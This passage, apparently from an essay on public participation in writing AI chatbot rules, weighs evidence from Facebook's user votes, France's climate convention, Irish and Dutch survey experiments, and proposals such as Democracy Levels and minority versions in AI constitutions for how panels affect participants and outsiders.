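Arnstein's account suggests that practice might also matter because it teaches residents to demand power. Model Cities was a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and about 15 of its first 75 cities came to share significant power with residents. In all but one, this happened because angry residents demanded it. Philadelphia's officials asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages that the leaders had not helped write. After a threat of protests, the residents won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council. Such residents had learned from earlier sham consultations what to ask for, but officials had not learned to offer it. Chatbot users have no neighbourhood organisations through which to make similar demands.

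### Facebook's votes on its own rules

In early 2009, Facebook users protested against new terms that seemed to give the company permanent rights over whatever they posted. Facebook responded by letting users vote on its site rules. A vote's result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory. Facebook held three such votes.

| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Majority | Facebook's decision |
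|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 665,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | About 74% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | About 340,000 | 900 million | 0.04% | About 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | About 670,000 | 1 billion | 0.07% | About 88% against the changes | Adopted them |

Facebook's last user vote was on changes that included ending such votes. Blocking the changes required a turnout of about 300 million, roughly 450 times the actual turnout. Facebook followed the majority only in 2009, when the majority agreed with the company. Users formally had delegated power, but the threshold was so high that the votes worked as consultation.

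Most users evidently didn't care enough to vote, if they knew about the votes at all, but they may still have valued having a say, since Frey and Stutzer argue that people can value a right they seldom use. Most had probably never expected to have any influence, so the votes aren't evidence that hundreds of millions of users were disappointed. The people most likely to feel let down were the 590,000 or so who voted to stop the changes in December 2012 and lost because turnout was too low for the vote to bind. Nobody seems to have measured how they felt. If an AI developer holds a binding vote with a turnout threshold nobody can reach, it raises the hopes of the participants who take the vote most seriously.

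### The French climate convention

Participants in France's Citizens' Convention on Climate recorded their disappointment. The convention brought together 150 people, chosen by lot, to propose ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They met over several weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 he rejected three and accepted the other 146.

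The government then weakened or dropped many of the members' proposals. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the government's bill set the limit at two and a half hours. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of ten for how it had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the emissions target.

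These members had a lot of influence for a citizens' panel, since a two-and-a-half-hour limit is a real change in the law. They gave the government low grades because they judged it against its promise. If it had promised only to read the proposals and then adopted a third of them, it might well have earned better grades. This resembles Folger's frustration effect, although the French case had no comparison group.

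The members graded the convention itself much higher, giving it about 6 out of 10 for its usefulness against climate change and between 7 and 8 for whether such conventions could improve democratic life. They could evidently be angry about the government's response and still think the method was worth using. None of these grades measures well-being, though, and members with strong views about the climate had reasons to give the government low grades that were unrelated to how it had treated them.

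### Stating in advance how much influence people will have

Facebook's threshold and Macron's promise both left room for people to expect more influence than they got. The simplest remedy is to tell participants beforehand how much influence they will have. Ovadya and colleagues provide a scale for this, the Democracy Levels, modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Applied to the rule on political questions, it would run as follows:

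| Level | Who decides how the chatbot handles political questions |
|---|---|
| L0 | The developer writes the rule alone |
| L1 | A panel advises, and the developer interprets the advice as it likes |
| L2 | The panel writes the rule, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The panel writes the rule, and the developer can't veto it if it is feasible |
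| L4 | A binding panel starts automatically, for example before each new model |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold the panels |

They place Anthropic's vote and Meta's forums at L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and its wider policy opinions are only advisory. Anthropic could have reached L2 if it had set its criteria for merging, rewriting and rejecting statements before the vote. That would have taken the company little effort, and participants would have known what criteria their statements had to meet.

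The scale also distinguishes between committing to follow a decision and being able to make it legally or technically binding. Facebook had made a public commitment but could still end the votes.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) also insist that anyone proposing public participation should say which rung of Arnstein's ladder it occupies, and why. In their view, asking for input without a duty to act on it can be legitimate, but people shouldn't confuse it with giving participants authority.

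Only indirect evidence suggests that telling participants how much influence they will have improves their experience. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students thought a procedure was fairer when they could give their opinion, even if it was too late to affect the decision, so people may value a modest role even when they can see how modest it is. Folger's frustration effect suggests that false hopes do harm. But no study appears to have compared the reactions of participants in an AI exercise who were told exactly how little influence they would have with those of participants who were told nothing. Telling people this might also discourage them from joining.

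### Giving reasons and reporting back

An organiser with the right to reject recommendations can still accept a duty to explain each rejection. Under L2 this duty has some force, because the developer must justify a veto by criteria it announced in advance. Bies and Shapiro (1988), in *Voice and Justification*, found that people judged a decision procedure fairer when they had a say, and also when the decision-maker gave a reason. The study concerned fairness in hiring and similar decisions, not well-being or AI rules, but it is more direct evidence than any that supports the other design choices. Giving reasons does not always satisfy participants. The French government explained itself at length to the members of its convention, who still rated it 3.3 out of 10.

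Reporting back is a smaller step, which only requires the organiser to tell participants what happened to their input. The case for it still rests on argument. In the study by Fulay and colleagues, some participants were troubled by not knowing whether anybody had looked at their profiles. This suggests that people want the information, but it doesn't show how much better they would feel if they had it. An organiser that adopted none of the input would also have to say so, and some participants would have been happier not knowing. The reason to tell them anyway is honesty more than their satisfaction.

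Participants could also judge the response themselves, as the French members did. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies could review whether institutions had acted legitimately. A panel scheduled to assess the developer's work would have some leverage even if its recommendations were advisory. It is unknown whether its members would enjoy the experience more.

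### Keeping the losing side's wording

Most exercises publish the winning rules and drop the rest. Beltoft and colleagues propose that an AI constitution should record lasting disagreements in its text. Their proposal is for models that a country develops for its own public, with Denmark as the example. A joint committee of developers and citizens would label every provision "settled", "underdetermined" or "contested". A provision is settled if nobody seriously objects to it, and underdetermined if the document deliberately leaves the matter open. It is contested if people still disagree after informed discussion. The document would then include a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who supported each and why.

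To keep the label rare, whoever requests it must show that the disagreement is shared by a group, not just held by individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts. The same committee writes all the versions so that no minority loses out because its text is badly drafted. The committee reviews contested provisions at set intervals, and a minority version can later become the main one. Similarly, judges sometimes adopt earlier dissenting opinions in constitutional courts.

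This would have helped the participant in the moral graph study who feared that her values card would lead people to follow false religions, because she could have seen her objection in the document even though most people preferred a different rule. The closest real examples are in the Snohomish assembly's report, which includes failed proposals and an environmental appendix, though members had to argue for the appendix.

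Beltoft and colleagues tested their proposal only in a computer simulation of whether hostile participants could corrupt the constitution. The simulation had 1,000 citizens, who could propose and contest provisions, and a committee of 50, half of them developers. When hostile citizens tried to push harmful provisions through, the process withstood them until they exceeded 55% of the population. The simulation involved no human participants, so the claim that people feel better when a constitution records their dissent rests on argument alone.

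Beltoft and colleagues assumed in their simulation that developers were never malicious, and the process was safest when developers held at least 75% of the committee's seats. They concede that this reduces citizens' real power. Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 proposals and claims were still waiting for the committee when the simulation ended. The committee could handle at most 2,000 in that time, so roughly one submission in five had received no answer. A developer that invites everyone to contribute needs enough staff to reply, or it will disappoint the people whose submissions go unanswered.

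### Independence from the commissioner

If the developer picks the question, the experts and the facilitators, it can control the result without using a veto. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Audrey Tang, therefore calls for a citizens' assembly that represents the world's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The September essay responds to the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had just said the industry needed to pace its development of AI. Landemore and Tang compare the companies, and the American and Chinese governments, to hunters who would all do best by catching a stag together but each chase a hare because they don't trust the others to stay. To slow down, the companies and governments need a way to check on one another and a witness all sides find credible. Evaluators who are engaged by the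 companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't provide that.

In Landemore's August plan, the companies would start by using their chatbots to ask the public what AI should and shouldn't do, because they already reach about a billion people each. Online discussions between people would follow, and then national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly, with the United Nations as its natural convener. The resulting constitution would still count as advice on Arnstein's ladder, because it would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that ignore it damage their reputations.

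Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests using federal contracts to give an outside body more influence. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three AI constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. Developers could ignore the choice, but only models that followed one of the three would qualify for the federal contracts the scheme covered. The council's influence would then depend on the government's purchasing power, which is more reliable than a developer's goodwill.

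These arguments all concern whether outsiders will trust the result and whether companies will act on it. They don't show that an independent process is better for the people who take part, and the little evidence on that question is mixed. In Snohomish County, greater independence might have prevented the complaints about the facilitators, but independence was also why members couldn't question county employees. An organiser could address both complaints by having an outside body control the agenda and requiring the decision-makers to attend and answer questions.

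## How people who did not take part judge the process

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. A panel of 1,000 would have one participant for every 1.2 million users. As an illustration, if each participant gained one unit of well-being from taking part, the total would be 1,000 units. If the exercise also gave every user one millionth of a unit, that would add 1,200 units.

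Users could gain that millionth of a unit from a small specification benefit, or from knowing that members of the public helped to write the rules. If the rules instead left each user a millionth of a unit worse off, the total loss would exceed what the participants gained. For a widely used chatbot, the case for a panel therefore depends mostly on how it affects people who were not on it. If the panel's rules are no better than the staff's, those people can benefit only from the process, and only if they hear about it.

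Most users probably won't hear about the panel. If 1% did, that would be 12 million people, and each would have to gain one twelve-thousandth of a unit to match the participants' total gain. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports that a little over 60% of its Irish respondents had heard of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, but that was a state body, and the media widely discussed its work on subjects such as abortion. An online vote about a chatbot is unlikely to become nearly as well known.

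Nobody seems to have measured whether hearing about a panel makes outsiders' lives better. Researchers have instead measured perceived legitimacy, usually by asking people whether a process was fair and whether they would accept the result. A developer has good reason to care about the answers, but they don't measure well-being, so the developer can't simply add them to the total benefit.

### Panels that governments follow and panels they overrule

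Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish adults to imagine that Ireland was deciding whether to introduce a basic income. The scheme would pay every adult €200 a week, replace most other benefits and raise taxes. Respondents said whether they supported it and then read about a fictional decision, which always went against them.

One third of respondents read about a decision made without a panel of randomly selected citizens. Another third read that such a panel had recommended what they wanted, but the final decision went against its advice. The rest read that the panel had recommended the opposite of what they wanted and the final decision followed its advice. Parliament made the final decision in half of the cases, and voters made it in a referendum in the other half.

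Respondents then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, both on scales from 0 to 10:

| What respondents read | Change in fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Panel whose advice prevailed, compared with no panel | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Panel whose advice lost, compared with no panel | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum, compared with parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

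The gain of 0.96 is about 37% of a standard deviation, a modest effect. When the panel's advice lost, the gain in fairness was less than half as large, and any gain in acceptance was too small to distinguish from chance. A referendum increased both fairness and acceptance more than either kind of panel did. Outsiders may prefer having a vote to having a few randomly chosen people speak for them, though Facebook's experience suggests that very few users of an online service would use it.

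Parliament's decision went against every respondent, so the panel had disagreed with them whenever parliament followed its advice and agreed with them whenever parliament rejected it. People therefore gave a process more credit when ordinary citizens opposed them and had influence than when ordinary citizens supported them and had none. The experiment can't separate two explanations for this. The more natural one is that outsiders care whether a panel has influence, but respondents also have more reason to suspect that a decision was sensible when a panel and parliament both reach it.

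A panel improved scores only among people who distrust politicians. Among respondents who rated their trust at 6 or more out of 10, it made no difference to either score, even when its advice prevailed. If distrust of technology companies works in the same way, a panel would improve the developer's reputation most among users who are suspicious of it, and not at all among those who already think it behaves well.

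Germann and colleagues found no sign that Irish respondents thought worse of a process when a panel was overruled than when there was no panel. A parallel Belgian experiment they discuss, by van Dijk and Lefevere, found that respondents did. They read mock newspaper articles about a panel on transport spending. Compared with a decision the government made alone, following the panel's advice raised perceived fairness by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, while ignoring the advice lowered it by about the same amount. Irish respondents may have been more forgiving because they had seen their governments adopt some panels' proposals but not others. Most chatbot users have no such experience, so it is hard to say whether they would react more like the Irish or the Belgian respondents.

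### Fairness and getting one's way

No one in Germann and colleagues' experiment got the decision they wanted, so it can't show how the effect of a panel compares with the effect of a favourable decision. In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Werner and Marien (2020) could compare the two, using twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In all twelve, people judged a process fairer when citizens took part than when their representatives decided alone.

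Only the three Dutch experiments concerned panels chosen by lot. Respondents watched a short cartoon in which their municipality faced a controversial choice. Either the mayor and councillors decided, or 40 residents drawn by lot discussed the matter and the municipality did what most of them wanted. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* gives the effects on perceived fairness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

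| Decision | Effect of a panel | Effect of getting one's way |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Whether to hire more police or more social workers | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Whether to cut police or social workers | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The panel had a somewhat larger average effect than the outcome (0.13 against 0.09), but only because of the second experiment, where respondents were choosing between two improvements and losing hardly bothered them. In all three experiments, the panel's effect was about as large for losers as for winners, so these results don't come only from people who were pleased with the decision.

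The data for the nine Swedish experiments come from Esaiasson and colleagues, who concluded that the outcome is by far the strongest influence on whether people accept a decision. These studies used procedures such as referendums, in which the respondents would have had a vote, so they provide little evidence about outsiders. Across all twelve experiments, the simple average effect is 0.17 for a participatory process and 0.21 for getting one's way. This gap is much smaller than Esaiasson and colleagues' conclusion would suggest, probably because the twelve experiments measured perceived fairness instead of acceptance. People can agree that a process was fair and still object strongly to the decision. Germann and colleagues also found that panels raised perceived fairness more than acceptance.

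The Dutch experiments also tested panels under best-case conditions, because the municipality always did what the panel wanted. Few AI exercises guarantee that the panel's wishes will be followed.

All of these experiments used fictional decisions, and there is less evidence about real panels. Van der Does and Jacquet, in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, reviewed 60 studies from 1999 to 2018 on how panels affect people who did not attend and whether the effects on members last. They judged the evidence for most of these effects to be tentative. The later experiments are better at identifying causes, but their participants read a few paragraphs and then answered questions about them, which is not much like glancing at a headline about a chatbot.

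### Who sits on the panel and how much power it has

Outsiders don't choose a panel's members and can't remove them, but they may accept its conclusions because the members resemble them. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in Northern Ireland by Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020), which found that people saw panel members as much more like themselves than politicians were. People who felt more similar to the members were also more willing to accept the panel's conclusion, even after accounting for whether they agreed with it. This was a correlation, though, and people who already liked the idea of a citizens' panel may have been readier to see its members as similar to themselves.

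Everyone in Anthropic's vote was an American who had already taken an interest in AI. If it matters to people who did not take part that the participants resemble them, a user in Jakarta, or one in Ohio who never thinks about AI, has less reason to feel that these voters spoke for her. A panel drawn from users around the world would do better, but a country with 1% of the users would have only about ten seats on a panel of 1,000.

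However, outsiders may pay little attention to how organisers choose members. *The right kind of participation?*, a survey experiment by Jacobs and Kaufmann, found that people considered a process more legitimate when it included a panel than when citizens had no part in it, but no more legitimate than when citizens could volunteer. A developer might therefore improve outsiders' opinions as much with an open invitation as with an expensive lottery. The lottery may still be worth paying for if it leads to better rules, since volunteers are less likely to resemble the people who will use the chatbot.

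Most people do not want citizen panels to have the last word. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports conjoint experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, in which respondents compared proposals whose features varied at random. Respondents found panels moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power or autonomy, and wanted safeguards such as a large membership or a large majority for any recommendation. Those who had served on a panel, and those who trusted other citizens more than politicians, were more willing to give panels power.

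People want panels to be advisory, but they give a process much less credit when the developer doesn't follow the panel's advice. These preferences are compatible, just as a patient can want a doctor to ask for a second opinion without wanting the second doctor to take over, and still be annoyed if the first doctor ignores it. A developer could probably satisfy most outsiders by keeping the final decision and usually following the panel's advice.

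### What people think of rules for AI

The studies discussed so far are about governments. Research on how outsiders judge public exercises about AI is scarce, and much of it addresses a slightly different question.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, told Germans about public discussions run by either AI or human facilitators. People were less willing to join a discussion run by AI and expected it to be worse. AI interviewers and mediators would let a developer consult millions of people cheaply, so these attitudes complicate any plan to include more outsiders. However, people were judging the discussions in advance. The AI interviewer in the study by Fulay and colleagues made participants feel more heard, and people who have never tried one may expect less than they would get.

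Surveys about who should set AI rules suggest that many people want expertise. Rose cites one in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails. He also reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue regulation. Neither result shows that people would oppose a public panel, but someone who wants independent experts in charge may not be reassured that a developer has consulted sixty randomly chosen residents. That person might think better of a panel that had questioned such experts and published their advice.

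Rose's evidence that public input can rebuild trust comes from Taiwan. Audrey Tang found that citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, while the government introduced new digital tools for public participation. Over the same years, though, Taiwan also elected a different government and coped unusually well with the first year of the pandemic. These figures can't show how much of the rise, if any, came from participation, though even a small share of 61 points would be a large effect.

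The most useful experiment would show everyone the same chatbot rules and vary only what they are told about who wrote them. Nobody seems to have published one. A developer could tell one group that its staff wrote the rules, another that a public panel wrote them, and a third that staff wrote them after rejecting most of a panel's proposals. If the effects were as large as those in Ireland, the developer would need about 115 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a panel whose advice was followed (0.37 standard deviations), and about 540 per group for one whose advice was not (0.17). The developer could also ask whether people felt better about using the chatbot, which would provide the first direct evidence of procedural utility for outsiders.

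The closest existing study, *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), compares two constitutions with different contents. It presents Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that turns large numbers of people's comments into a list of principles. Some of the comments are general statements about how AI should behave, and others are the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another. A language model rewrites each comment as a general principle, software groups similar principles, and the model summarises the most central ones in each group. A scoring system then selects the final list.

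An older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, has to infer those reasons from people's choices alone. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Someone preferred the longer of two replies because the shorter one asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which seemed dismissive. Given only that choice, a model might instead infer that people like detail.

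In a survey, people preferred the constitution produced by the new method, both for themselves and for governing AI more widely. They also considered it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. The survey tested the text of the constitutions rather than the process behind them. The new constitution drew on general statements about matters such as privacy and safety, which rarely come up when people compare ordinary chatbot answers, so the two documents covered different things. Even respondents who knew how each was made could have preferred the new one for its contents. Both constitutions also came from ordinary people's input, so the survey did not compare a publicly sourced constitution with one written by a company's staff.

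The survey is therefore better evidence of a specification benefit, though a limited one. Bell and colleagues trained a model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the new constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. The survey can't show whether outsiders value the public's involvement. The comments came from existing datasets, so the people who wrote them hadn't helped write a constitution.

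Legal scholars have reasons to doubt that a panel would much improve a developer's standing. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes a conceptual argument that draws on others' research, such as Tom Tyler's work on fair procedures. He notes that social media gave far more people the means to speak in public, yet many still questioned why a few companies should set the rules. People could raise the same objection to an AI system even if it behaved perfectly.

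Abiri thinks regulators should place AI rule-making in institutions that a society already treats as authoritative, explain the rules in terms its members find credible, and give people an impartial way to challenge decisions. He thinks Meta's Oversight Board falls short because its reasoned opinions can make the way Meta uses its power more acceptable but can't justify Meta having that power. If he is right, news of a panel might improve people's opinion of how a developer wrote a particular rule without changing their opinion of its right to make rules at all. An experiment could easily measure both opinions.

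### Outsiders who overestimate the public's influence

A panel member knows what she recommended and can look for it in the published rules, but someone who reads that "the public helped to write" a chatbot's rules has only the company's account or a journalist's summary of it. People who did not take part may therefore see the process as legitimate because they misunderstand it.

Such mistakes are common even when the information is accurate. A few questions after reading the scenario, 22% of Germann and colleagues' respondents could not correctly say whether a panel had been involved. Of those who had read about a panel, 34% could not recall what it had recommended. The main results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything, so confusion doesn't explain them. The respondents had passed an attention check and were being paid to read, so casual news readers would presumably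 remember less.

A developer can benefit from a vague announcement about its panel without lying. Suppose it rejects most of the panel's recommendations, and its users react as the Irish respondents did. If everyone understands what happened, perceived fairness rises by 0.45 points. If a vague announcement leads half of them to believe that the developer followed the panel's advice, the average rise is about 0.7. The incentive to be vague is greater under the Belgian results, because a clear announcement would leave the developer worse off than if it had never held a panel, while a vague one would leave it about where it started. These figures assume that people who wrongly believe the developer followed the advice react as they would if it had, which is plausible until they learn otherwise.

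If the Irish pattern holds for companies, the users who trusted the developer least are the most likely to change their opinion. They may have had good reasons for their distrust, and a panel without influence would not have removed those reasons.

Even an honest announcement might lead outsiders to ask fewer questions. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that democratic legitimacy requires citizens to demand justification from those in authority, and that panels can be useful to the authorities in ways that sideline or undermine such demands. A user who hears that people like her have already examined the rules may see no need to do so herself. That would be reasonable only if she knew how much the panel's conclusions counted. The developer could state in the first sentence of its announcement how many recommendations the panel made and how many were adopted.
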